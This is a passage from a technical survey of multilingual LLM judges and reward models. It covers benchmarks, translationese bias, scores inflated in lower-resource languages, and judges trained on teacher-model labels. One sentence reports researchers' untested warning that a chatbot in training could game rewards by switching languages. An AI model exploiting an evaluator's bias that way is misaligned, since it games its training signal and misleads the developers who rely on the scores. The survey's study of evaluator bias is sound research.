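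The main weakness of building items separately for each language is that accuracy can drop because the items are harder. A translated benchmark uses the same questions in every language, so a drop must come from either the evaluator or the translation. But translated items carry over the topics and preferences of English speakers, and they can't test how well an evaluator judges a Galician rhyme. They also can't show whether it recognises natural writing, because both responses are translations.

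Son and colleagues argue that their benchmark, MM-Eval, predicts a reward model's practical usefulness better than M-RewardBench does. They had a small model write 32 answers to each of a set of competition mathematics problems in several languages, then used each of five reward models to choose the best answer. The reward models' results correlated strongly with their MM-Eval scores (R² = 0.85) but hardly at all with their M-RewardBench scores. Five models are too few to settle the matter, and about 40% of MM-Eval's main items are also mathematics problems.

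### Scores that drift to the middle

A separate part of MM-Eval does use parallel text, in 122 languages. Its items come from a reading test that human translators had translated into each language. The better response is a passage, a question and possible answers from the same test. The worse response combines parts of different tests and makes no sense. The evaluators scored each response on its own.

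In languages with less training text, the intact tests scored lower and the scrambled ones scored higher, so both moved towards the middle of the scale. This differs from the general leniency that Hada and colleagues found in GPT-4, because here good responses lost points.

Feedback from one trained judge, Prometheus 2 8x7B, suggests that it could not read some of the texts and made up content to grade instead. It gave an intact English test about early humans a 5 and correctly described its contents. It gave the Malayalam version a 1, on the grounds that the question was about the battery life of a device, which the test never mentioned. It also gave a scrambled Amharic test a 5 and praised its passage on library services, although the passage was about courier companies.

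A team that reads only the English feedback would find it detailed and confident, even if it didn't fit the text. The Yoruba team could check for this without a Yoruba reader by giving the judge Yoruba translations of English texts and comparing its comments with the originals.

Son and colleagues summarise the drift with a language consistency index. For each language $i$, they take the gap $\Delta S_i$ between the average scores of the intact and scrambled tests, and divide it by the largest gap in any language:

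$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

If the gap is 4 points in English, 3 in Hindi and 2 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. Commercial judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely got above 0.6. But an evaluator with a gap of only 0.1 points in every language would score a perfect 1.

### A preference for machine translation

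A benchmark in which everything is translated can't show whether an evaluator scores text higher because it is translated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. Translationese is wording typical of translated text, and they define translationese bias as a judge's tendency to prefer machine-translated text to text written by people, even when the machine translation contains mistakes.

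They took human texts in 30 languages, ten from each of three resource levels, and used NLLB to translate each text out of its language and back. The result says roughly the same thing in the wording of a machine translation. They kept the two versions within 5% of each other in length. In some pairs, they also put a factual error into the machine version. A judge then saw each pair in both orders, and they counted only verdicts that stayed the same:

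$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge prefers the machine version in both orders}}{\text{pairs where its verdict is the same in both orders}}$$

If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and prefers the machine version in 40 of them, its bias score is 0.25.

GPT-4o had little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones such as Amharic, Khmer and Zulu. However, the measure can't fully separate a preference for the machine version from a failure to identify the better text. A judge with no preference would score about 0.5, so a rise from near 0 to 0.5 could reflect that failure alone. Only scores above 0.5 show that the judge favours the machine version.

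The main test also used the same reading dataset as MM-Eval, so its "human" texts in languages other than English are translations made by people. Later tests added summaries and open-ended answers, including some in Yoruba.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges prefer machine-translated text for two reasons. It may produce patterns inside the model that are closer to those for English text, and it may be easier to predict from an English translation. They measured both, and judges preferred the machine translation more often when its patterns were closer to English or it was more predictable. These are only correlations, but they fit Wendler and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 processes other languages in a space close to English.

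### Training a judge to ignore translationese

The proposed remedy, DIBJudge, splits the judge's input into two internal representations. One is meant to hold what matters for the verdict, and the other to hold the signs of translation. The judge uses only the first when it writes its verdict. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\text{total loss} = L_1 + \beta L_2 + \gamma L_3 + \lambda L_4$$

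The first term penalises wrong verdicts. The second limits how much information the first representation can hold, leaving less room for irrelevant detail. The third trains the other representation to capture predictability and closeness to English. The fourth penalises correlation between the two representations, which helps keep signs of translation out of the one that the judge uses. The weights $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

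Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the bias score by an average of 80% on the reading tests, 56% on open-ended answers and 75% on summaries. The largest improvements were in low-resource languages. When Zhang and colleagues tried the last three terms separately, the penalty on correlation reduced bias most. Using all three together gave the best accuracy.

The method also reduced a bias it wasn't designed to address, lowering the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.55 to 0.31. But by default the training used text back-translated with the same NLLB model as the test, so the method may reduce bias less on translationese from other systems. Those systems include many chatbots, which now produce their own translationese when they write in a low-resource language.

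### Recent scores

DIBJudge also has the best published scores on the two text benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran all the models in this table.

| Evaluator | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIBJudge, Qwen3 8B | 91.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% |
| mR3, Qwen3 8B | 90.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron Multilingual 49B | 89.7% | 88.8% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 88.1% | 77.5% |
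| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.7% | 78.0% | 69.4% |

The gap between English and the translated versions has almost disappeared. Even M-Prometheus, a judge trained largely on synthetic examples, scores slightly higher on the translated M-RewardBench than on the English version. *CroCo* (2026) found that two newer open models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Qwen3.6, beat every evaluator in the original M-RewardBench study. Small differences between papers mean little, since GPT-4o scored 81% when Gureja and colleagues tested it and 86% in *CroCo*.

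MM-Eval separates the models more clearly than M-RewardBench does. Nemotron and mR3 are almost level on M-RewardBench but 9 points apart on MM-Eval, so a team that used only the translated benchmark would think them equally good. The table includes none of the leading commercial models of late 2026, which would probably score higher than GPT-4o. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language in either M-RewardBench or the main part of MM-Eval, so Yoruba is in neither.

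## Higher scores for lower-resource languages

Preference benchmarks can't reveal inflated scores, so Zhou and colleagues gave evaluators the same responses in 23 languages and compared the scores. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores.

### The same responses in 23 languages

The responses came from RewardBench and its translations in M-RewardBench, with 100 per language from each of four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers scored only the worse response in each pair, because scores for the better ones varied less and were more likely to reach the top of the scale.

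Four of the eight evaluators were judges: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, the only one trained for multilingual evaluation. The judges were instructed to give a whole number from 1 to 5, without an explanation, and were given no criteria for a 3 or a 4. For a Hindi answer, these instructions were in Hindi. The other four evaluators were reward models: URM, BTRM and two from the Skywork family, one built on Llama and one on Gemma. Their input was only the user's request and the response.

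The table gives averages over all four categories for ten of the languages. Reward models have no common scale, so their scores are in standardised units, which show the order of the languages but not the size of the shift in points.

| Language | Judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 0.17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
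| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The judges' average scores range over half a point, from Italian, the lowest, to Hindi, the highest. Without Hindi, the range is 0.31 points. All four judges scored Hindi above English, by 0.26 to 0.60 points.

The reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl pages (Spearman correlation −0.81). The correlation was weaker for the judges. Indonesian is an exception, because it scored as low as Chinese despite having much less data. The five languages that the reward models scored highest (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian) all use non-Latin scripts, so script may explain part of the apparent effect of web share.

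Individual evaluators also differed more than the averages show. Of the 23 languages, M-Prometheus scored English fourth-highest on average and Arabic fourth-lowest. Two reward models built on the same version of Llama had a correlation of 0.59 between their average scores for each language, but the correlation was close to zero for some other pairs of evaluators.

These shifts are small compared with the differences between responses. The paper's significance tests imply that language accounts for about 1% of the variation in the judges' individual scores, and for between 1% and 6.5% of the variation in the reward models' scores. The shifts can still have large effects, because each one moves most scores in a language in the same direction.

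### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

Suppose the Yoruba team's judge scores Yoruba answers half a point higher than equally good English ones, and the team blocks any answer that scores below 3. The table shows invented scores for four pairs of answers, each in both languages.

| Pair | English, better | English, worse | Yoruba, better | Yoruba, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
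| 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The judge ranks the better answer higher in every pair, so its pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages. But six of the eight Yoruba answers pass the threshold, including two that are the worse of their pair, compared with three of the eight English answers.

The extra half point also cancels out in standard reward model training, which uses only the difference between two scores. If both responses in each training pair are in the same language, training doesn't prevent the model from learning to add a different amount to the scores for each language.

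To measure the effect in real scores, Zhou and colleagues set a threshold for each model and category that about half of all responses would pass. They applied it to every language and compared the acceptance rates, meaning the shares of responses that passed. On harder chat, the rates in the most and least favoured languages were 43 percentage points apart. The paper gives this as the maximum, but it appears to be an average over the four reward models, because Skywork's Llama-based model had a gap of 44 points on safety. It accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

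One of the safety prompts asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better response questions the premise and the worse one accepts it. The Skywork model ranked them correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the threshold blocked it only in English.

The paper somewhat overstates how well the evaluators scored on the usual measure. Its abstract puts their accuracy above 90%, which is true of many single results, but the eight evaluators' averages range from 80% to 91%. These figures cover only ordinary chat and safety, and they count ties as correct, which helps judges that give whole-number scores. Over all four categories, Gureja and colleagues measured 76% for URM and 71% for BTRM.

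Accuracy also varied by language. On ordinary chat, the Llama-based Skywork model judged 99% of pairs correctly in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. A preference benchmark would therefore have shown that this model was less accurate in Hindi and Hebrew, but not that it also gave higher scores in those languages.

The shift matters when a team compares scores with a fixed threshold, as safety filters often do. It can also work against a language with plenty of text. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, would have moderated about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. The shift doesn't matter when a team uses a reward model to pick the best of several Yoruba answers, because it raises all their scores by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues warn that a chatbot in training could learn to earn higher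 rewards by switching languages, but they didn't test this.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

The researchers hypothesize that scores are higher in a language an evaluator handles less well because its uncertainty leads it to apply a looser standard.

To measure uncertainty, they took the model that each reward model was built on and calculated its total surprise at a response. If $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of the response and $c$ is the user's request, the total is

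$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}, c)$$

A token to which the model gave a low probability adds a lot to the sum. The content is the same in every language, so a higher total should mean that the language is harder for the model.

Researchers usually divide this sum by the number of tokens, but here that would hide the effect. Suppose an English answer has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 3, and its Hebrew translation has 250 tokens with the same average. The totals are then 300 and 750. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the model underlying URM, where the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, while the average per token was 34.0 in Hebrew and 33.5 in English.

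These averages suggest an error in the measurement. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a model that assigned them all equal probability would average 11.8 per token in natural logarithms. A working language model shouldn't average above 33, which is far worse than random guessing. If the average also barely changes between languages, the total is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so for this model the measure may mainly reflect how many tokens the tokeniser splits each language's text into.

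Languages with higher total surprise got higher scores. The correlation was 0.81 with all four reward models pooled, and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models. URM's correlation of 0.35 could be due to chance.

Other measures of uncertainty don't use token probabilities. URM predicts five separate qualities of a response, and the disagreement among these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with a language's average score. But it had a correlation of 0.92 with the scores of individual responses, so it may simply grow as the score does. Better evidence comes from the judges Qwen and Llama, which each judged every response five times, with reasoning. Languages whose five judgments varied more in meaning got higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama.

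### How much uncertainty explains

If uncertainty were the whole explanation, knowing the language of a response wouldn't help to predict its score once the model's surprise was known. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three regressions for each reward model and category:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{NLL}$$

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \gamma_\ell$$

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{NLL} + \gamma_\ell$$

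Here $\gamma_\ell$ is a separate constant for each language. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each regression explains in five of the 16 cases.

| Reward model and category | Surprise only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| BTRM, safety | 1.7% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| URM, safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| Skywork (Gemma), ordinary chat | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
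| Skywork (Llama), harder chat | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |

Adding the language to the first regression significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 cases, all except URM on safety. Uncertainty as measured here is therefore at most part of the explanation. The language constant also captures everything else that differs between languages, including translation quality, so the improvement doesn't prove that the evaluators respond to the language itself.

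The researchers also checked whether more surprising responses score higher within a single language. On harder chat, BTRM scored them higher and URM scored them lower in all 23 languages. Longer responses have a higher total surprise, so this difference may largely reflect whether a model scores long answers higher. The cause of the shift remains unsettled.

### Correcting the scores for each language

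The proposed remedy is to subtract a fixed offset from every score in a language. The offset is the average score in that language, $\mu_\ell$, minus the average over all languages, $\mu$:

$$\hat{b}(\ell) = \mu_\ell - \mu$$

The correction cut the gap in acceptance rates by an average of 60.9% across the four reward models and four categories. The average gap fell from 33.4 points to 11.6, and the gap on safety from 36.9 to 12.2. The researchers calculated the offsets from the same responses they tested them on, so the correction may work less well on new responses.

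An offset can't remove the whole gap because the spread of scores also differs between languages. After the correction, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. Some responses also gain or lose points in one language but not in others. The correction depends on identifying the language correctly, which can fail when a text mixes languages.

The offset has to come from the same content in every language. If the Yoruba team subtracted the average score of its own chatbot's Yoruba answers, it would also remove any real difference in quality between those answers and the English ones. Poor translations cause a similar problem because they may deserve lower scores.

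Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a correction that uses several judges and no human labels. It estimates how far a judge $j$ departs from the others in a language $\ell$:

$$\hat{\beta}(\ell, j) = \bar{S}(\ell, j) - \bar{S}(\cdot, j) - \bar{S}(\ell, \cdot) + \bar{S}(\cdot, \cdot)$$

$\bar{S}$ is an average score, and a dot means the average covers all languages or all judges. Suppose judge A averages 3.0 in English and 3.5 in Yoruba, and judge B averages 3.2 and 3.7. Both score half a point higher in Yoruba, but every $\hat{\beta}$ is zero because the shift is the same for both. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that correcting a shared shift requires an outside reference, such as human ratings.

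They also report that the correction raised a five-judge panel's agreement with the M-RewardBench labels from 68.7% to 76.6%. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which the corrections for each language add up to zero across the judges. The correction therefore shouldn't change the panel's average score, which they compared with the labels.

### A higher scale or missed faults

Because Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse responses, their results could mean either that evaluators score everything higher in Hindi or that they miss faults in Hindi that they would catch in English. If they miss faults, only bad answers gain points, and subtracting an offset from all Hindi scores would unfairly penalise good ones.

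Some of the results suggest that the judges miss faults. Their scores for Hindi and English differed most on harder chat (0.75 points), where the worse response often looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The difference on reasoning was only 0.33. Evaluators were also often less accurate in the languages they scored highest, which wouldn't happen if every response gained the same amount.

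Other studies also fit this interpretation. Son and colleagues found that in languages with less text, scrambled reading tests gained points and intact ones lost them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that judges give higher scores in higher-resource languages, the opposite of the pattern here. One of these, by Fu and Liu, scored only answers that were supposed to be correct. Both patterns can occur if judges are worse at telling good answers from bad ones in a low-resource language.

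The judges' scores also covered a narrower range for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), native speakers' average scores for the models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.89 to 2.89. On language quality, the speakers gave 3.82 to YandexGPT and 2.33 to the much older GPT-2, but the judges rated GPT-2 slightly higher, at 2.66 to YandexGPT's 2.56.

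Missed faults probably explain only part of the higher scores. Skywork's acceptance rate was 44 points higher in Ukrainian than in English, but its accuracy was only 6 points lower, which suggests that the better Ukrainian responses also received higher scores. Scoring the better responses in every language would show how much each explanation contributes.

Mehrabi and colleagues came close to such a test because they scored mostly good texts and two of their four judges were also in this study. The average English score ranged from 0.13 points below to 0.21 points above the average for 18 low-resource African languages, depending on the prompt. These results show no consistent tendency for good answers to score higher in low-resource languages, but many of the texts scored close to 5, which left little room for higher scores.

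### Translated instructions, translated responses and newer judges

The half-point shift in the judges' scores may come partly from their instructions, which were in a different language each time. Translating only the instructions changed Aya's scores in the tests by Mehrabi and colleagues. The reward models had no instructions, so their results are better evidence that the language of the response affects the score.

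Translation may also have affected the responses. The reward models gave their lowest scores to English, the only language with original text. The other versions came from Google Translate. Zhang and colleagues found that judges prefer machine translation, which could help explain the low English scores. This preference could explain the order of the other 22 languages only if it is stronger in some of them than in others.

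Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on safety and harder chat with two newer judges, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 32B, and found the same pattern. Both judges gave Hindi and Hebrew some of their highest scores and English some of their lowest. The gap between GPT-4.1 Mini's highest and lowest language averages was about 0.6 points in both categories. Qwen3's gap was 0.71 on harder chat and 1.28 on safety, even though it reasoned before scoring. GPT-4.1 Mini was always a budget model, and much stronger models than either are now available, although the paper calls both frontier judges.

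There is little independent evidence on newer models. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* reports the same finding but is by the same four researchers. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites the finding as background. Mahmood and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, by having them score the same software work with prompts in eight languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored the work 36 points higher than GPT-5.4 with English prompts but 11 points lower with Spanish ones. Language still affected these judges' scores, but the study doesn't show whether they are more generous in lower-resource languages.

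The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the 23 languages is low-resource, despite the paper's title. The paper's own classification puts 17 of them, including Hindi, Persian and Arabic, in the high-resource group and the other six in the middle group. The trend could continue in languages like Yoruba, but it could also reverse if an evaluator understands so little that it gives everything low scores.

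One result from Igbo, another Nigerian language, suggests that automatic evaluators score generously. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 1,238 open-ended answers from seven models and gave higher average scores than the human annotator on every criterion. It gave every GPT-4o mini answer full marks on two criteria. But automatic evaluators are often more generous than people in high-resource languages too, so this doesn't show that Gemini is more generous in Igbo than in English.

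## Judges trained on the verdicts of an English-centred teacher

A team can train a smaller judge of its own instead of prompting a commercial model. It costs little to run, and its scores don't shift whenever a company updates a model. But training takes tens of thousands of graded answers, and few languages have that many graded by people. Some developers of translation metrics have collected human ratings for African languages, whereas developers of general-purpose judges have mostly used a teacher model to produce the graded answers, and the usual teachers are English-centred.

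### How Prometheus learned from GPT-4

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, set the pattern that many later judges follow. They began by writing 50 grading rubrics themselves. GPT-4 then did the rest of the work:

1. It expanded the 50 rubrics to 1,000. One of them might ask whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss.
2. It wrote 20 user requests to suit each rubric, or 20,000 in total.
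3. It wrote five responses to each request, one for each score from 1 to 5, plus an extra top-scoring response to serve as a reference answer.
4. It wrote feedback explaining why each response deserved its score.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the resulting 100,000 examples. They trained it to take the request, response, rubric and reference answer as input and reproduce GPT-4's feedback, followed by the score.

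GPT-4 wrote each response to match a score it was given, such as 2 points, and that score became the gold label. It did not grade existing answers in this process. Prometheus therefore learned to recognise what GPT-4 writes when told to write a poor answer, which may not look much like the poor answers of real chatbots.

The test results suggest that this matters. On new examples made in the same way, with new rubrics, scores from the larger version of Prometheus had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's own scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with those labels. Kim and colleagues point out that Prometheus had trained on this kind of data, and that GPT-4 doesn't always give a response the score that the response was written to earn.

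Prometheus was also tested on three sets of answers from real chatbots, with GPT-4's grades as the gold labels. Its grades had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's on each set. When GPT-4 graded the same answers again, its new grades had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.95 with its earlier ones. Prometheus matched GPT-4's grades closely only on text that GPT-4 had written.

Prometheus's scores correlated with human graders' scores about as strongly as GPT-4's did (0.90 compared with 0.88), but the comparison covered only 45 items and left out code and mathematics.

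### What passes from teacher to student

Suppose the Yoruba team used a teacher model to write its training examples. The teacher's best Yoruba answers would get a 5, whatever a Yoruba speaker thought of them. If those answers read like translated English, the student would learn to give translated English full marks. And if the teacher confuses ọkọ (husband) with ọkọ̀ (vehicle), it can't deliberately put that mistake into a low-scoring answer, so the training examples may never penalise it.

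A student may also pick up its teacher's preference for a particular style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested a related effect in English. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They then compared these student chatbots in pairs, with each pair's two teachers as judges.

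Their measure compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher, $W_{\text{own}}$, with the average $\bar{W}$ of its win rates from the two judges:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}$$

The leakage score averages this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, its average win rate is 50% and the leakage is 20%. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage was 24% with one base model and 28% with another. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, perhaps because those two teachers write similarly.

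The judges in these comparisons were the teachers themselves, but Li and colleagues also count a judge as related to a model if it was fine-tuned on that model's output. This could easily affect the Yoruba team. If its chatbot and its judge both learned from GPT-4o, the judge might prefer the chatbot to a rival that writes more natural Yoruba. The bias was strongest on subjective questions. It is hard to detect because most developers don't disclose their training data.

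A test labelled by the same teacher can't reveal any of this. Suppose the teacher labels 100 Yoruba answers as good or bad, and Yoruba speakers would reject 20 of those labels. A student that reproduces 95 of the labels scores 95% on the test, but it agrees with the speakers on only 75 to 85 answers. A judge that agreed with the speakers every time would score 80%. The test therefore ranks the student above the better judge, and adding more items labelled the same way wouldn't help.

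*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this problem in four trained English judges, including Prometheus. Each did well on the kind of test its developers had built, but most did much worse on other tests. On one set of answer pairs with human labels, Prometheus was right 45% of the time even when it graded the two answers separately, while GPT-4 was right 76% of the time. On pairs where the wrong answer looked more polished, a smaller version of Prometheus chose correctly only 17% to 33% of the time, well below chance.

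Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that classifies text but writes no feedback, on the same data as Prometheus. Its correlation with the labels in Prometheus's own test was about 0.82, again higher than GPT-4's. Doing well on that test evidently doesn't require much understanding. These judges are several years old, but later multilingual judges reuse the same training data.

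### English references for answers in other languages

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, extended the method to Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Their judge, Hercule, reads a question and an answer in one of these languages, but uses an English rubric and reference answer and writes its feedback in English. It therefore does not need reference answers in Telugu or Urdu, which are scarce.

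GPT-4o translated the questions and answers in the Prometheus data into the six languages. Human experts checked 100 translations per language and rejected fewer than 5%. Doddapaneni and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each language.

They also built a test set, RECON, from 500 prompts written by people. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, the reference answers and the responses, aiming each response at a score from 1 to 5. These target scores became the labels after the researchers checked the responses against them. Translators corrected the translated versions but left the deliberate mistakes in.

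The researchers measured agreement on RECON with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises near misses less than large errors. Hercule averaged 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.64. In a separate check, three native speakers per language graded real chatbots' answers to 100 of the prompts, and the researchers correlated each judge's scores with the speakers' average.

| Language | RECON labels: GPT-4o | RECON labels: Hercule | Native speakers: GPT-4o | Native speakers: Hercule |
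|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Telugu | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Hercule matched native speakers better than GPT-4o did in three of the four languages. In Hindi it matched them less well, despite leading GPT-4o on RECON, so the check against native speakers was necessary. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only 100 prompts per language. The speakers also agreed only weakly with one another (0.38 to 0.46).

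Without reference answers, the trained judges' average kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.66. This was still slightly above GPT-4o's, possibly because the judges had learned how GPT models write at each score level. French references worked about as well as English ones.

A judge trained only on the English data had a kappa of 0.69 in German but only 0.08 in Hindi. A judge trained only on the German data reached 0.70 in Hindi, so the base model's Hindi must have been good enough for the task. The English-trained judge may have failed in Hindi because its training data included no answers in a different language from their references.

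Doddapaneni and colleagues also read the cases where a judge's score was at least two points off. On reasoning problems, the judge often ignored the reference and worked out its own solution, which tended to be right in German and French but wrong in the lower-resource languages. Some texts were too long for the judge to process in full. This affected about 20% of the Telugu examples, because the tokeniser splits Telugu into so many pieces.

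### Training examples written in each language

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, suspected that translated training data had appeared to work well for Hercule because the test was also translated. They had a different teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write new examples directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They chose Claude because it wrote more fluently than OpenAI's models in languages other than English. They call this data "natively multilingual", but no native speaker wrote or graded it.

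Sonnet also produced 80,000 examples of translation grading. For each source text, it wrote five translations of deliberately different quality. Pombal and colleagues added all this to English examples made with GPT-4 and trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the combined data.

To find out which ingredients mattered, they trained several judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the two preference benchmarks, along with two other measures. The literary translation column shows the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the judge's ratings of translated book passages and those of student annotators. For the last column, each judge picked the best of 30 answers from a small chatbot, and the figure is how often its picks would beat the chatbot's usual answers.

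| Base model and training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Picking answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English only | 54.3% | 64.5% | 0.07 | 61.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, English only | 59.0% | 73.3% | 0.25 | 60.5% |
| EuroLLM 9B, English only | 62.6% | 72.5% | 0.24 | 63.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English only | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.28 | 61.4% |
| Qwen, plus three languages, translated | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.22 | 66.5% |
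| Qwen, plus three languages, native | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.32 | 68.7% |
| Qwen, plus five languages, native | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.34 | 66.1% |
| Qwen, plus translation grading | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.42 | 59.7% |

Benchmark accuracy depended most on the base model. Replacing Mistral with Qwen added 10 points on MM-Eval and 14 on M-RewardBench, more than any of the extra data did. Aya and EuroLLM both did worse than Qwen on the benchmarks, even though they were built for many languages.

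In the same three languages, judges trained on native data scored 2 points higher on MM-Eval than judges trained on translated data, but about 1 point lower on M-RewardBench. On MM-Eval, they scored barely higher than judges trained on English data alone. Pombal and colleagues call native data crucial, which is too strong a claim for these benchmark results.

Native data has a clearer advantage in the last two columns, but in the last one another language model decided which answers won. The literary translation results are more convincing because people rated the passages. The examples of translation grading helped most on that test, but it covers only English, German and Chinese, so it can't show whether the same method works in a low-resource language.

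The largest finished model, with 14 billion parameters, was 9 points more accurate than its base model on MM-Eval but 1 point less accurate on M-RewardBench. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, it was one of the judges that gave higher scores in Hindi than in English, although its training data included Hindi.

### Knowing Basque or training on Basque

Basque is a harder test because it has far less text than most of these languages and no close relatives. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges on the original Prometheus data in English, Spanish and Basque. Llama 3.1 70B translated the data into Spanish, and Latxa 70B, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, translated it into Basque.

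Zubiaga and colleagues first compared English rubrics with translated ones, leaving the questions and answers in the target language. On RECON, with English instructions at test time, judges trained with English rubrics had a correlation of 0.73 with the labels, and judges trained with translated rubrics had 0.56. The second group may have done worse partly because the test instructions were in a different language from those in training. But English instructions at test time gave better results than translated ones however the judges were trained, so Zubiaga and colleagues kept the rubrics in English from then on. Mehrabi and colleagues got a less clear result with untrained judges, where the effect of translating the instructions depended on the model.

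The paper also compared training a model built for Basque on English examples with training a general model on Basque examples. The main text gives a correlation of 0.760 for Latxa 8B, the Basque model, and 0.717 for Llama 8B, the general one. The appendix gives 0.765 and 0.683. The appendix figures are probably right, because they reproduce the averages reported elsewhere in the paper. They make Latxa's advantage nearly twice as large.

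The table shows the appendix figures for all 8-billion-parameter judges on the Basque version of RECON. The third base model is a version of Llama trained for reasoning.

| Base model | Trained on English | Trained on Basque | Trained on all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.556 | 0.683 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 0.586 | 0.728 | 0.760 |
| Latxa | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.805 |

Training on Basque examples helped the two general models a lot but made no difference to Latxa, which had already been pretrained on Basque. All three models judged Basque best when trained on all three languages together, but this mixture lowered the average correlation in English from 0.84 to 0.79.

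Doddapaneni and colleagues found the opposite for Indian languages. A judge built on Sarvam 2B, a model made for those languages, had a lower kappa (0.57) than one built on Gemma 2B, a general model of about the same size (0.62). The findings may differ because the two specialised models were made differently. Latxa started as Llama and kept much of its general ability, while Sarvam's developers trained it mostly on a narrower collection of synthetic text.

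A Yoruba team could therefore look for a strong general model adapted to Yoruba. But fluency alone isn't enough, as N-ATLaS's low scores on *NaijaFacts* showed.

### GPT-4o's labels and people's labels

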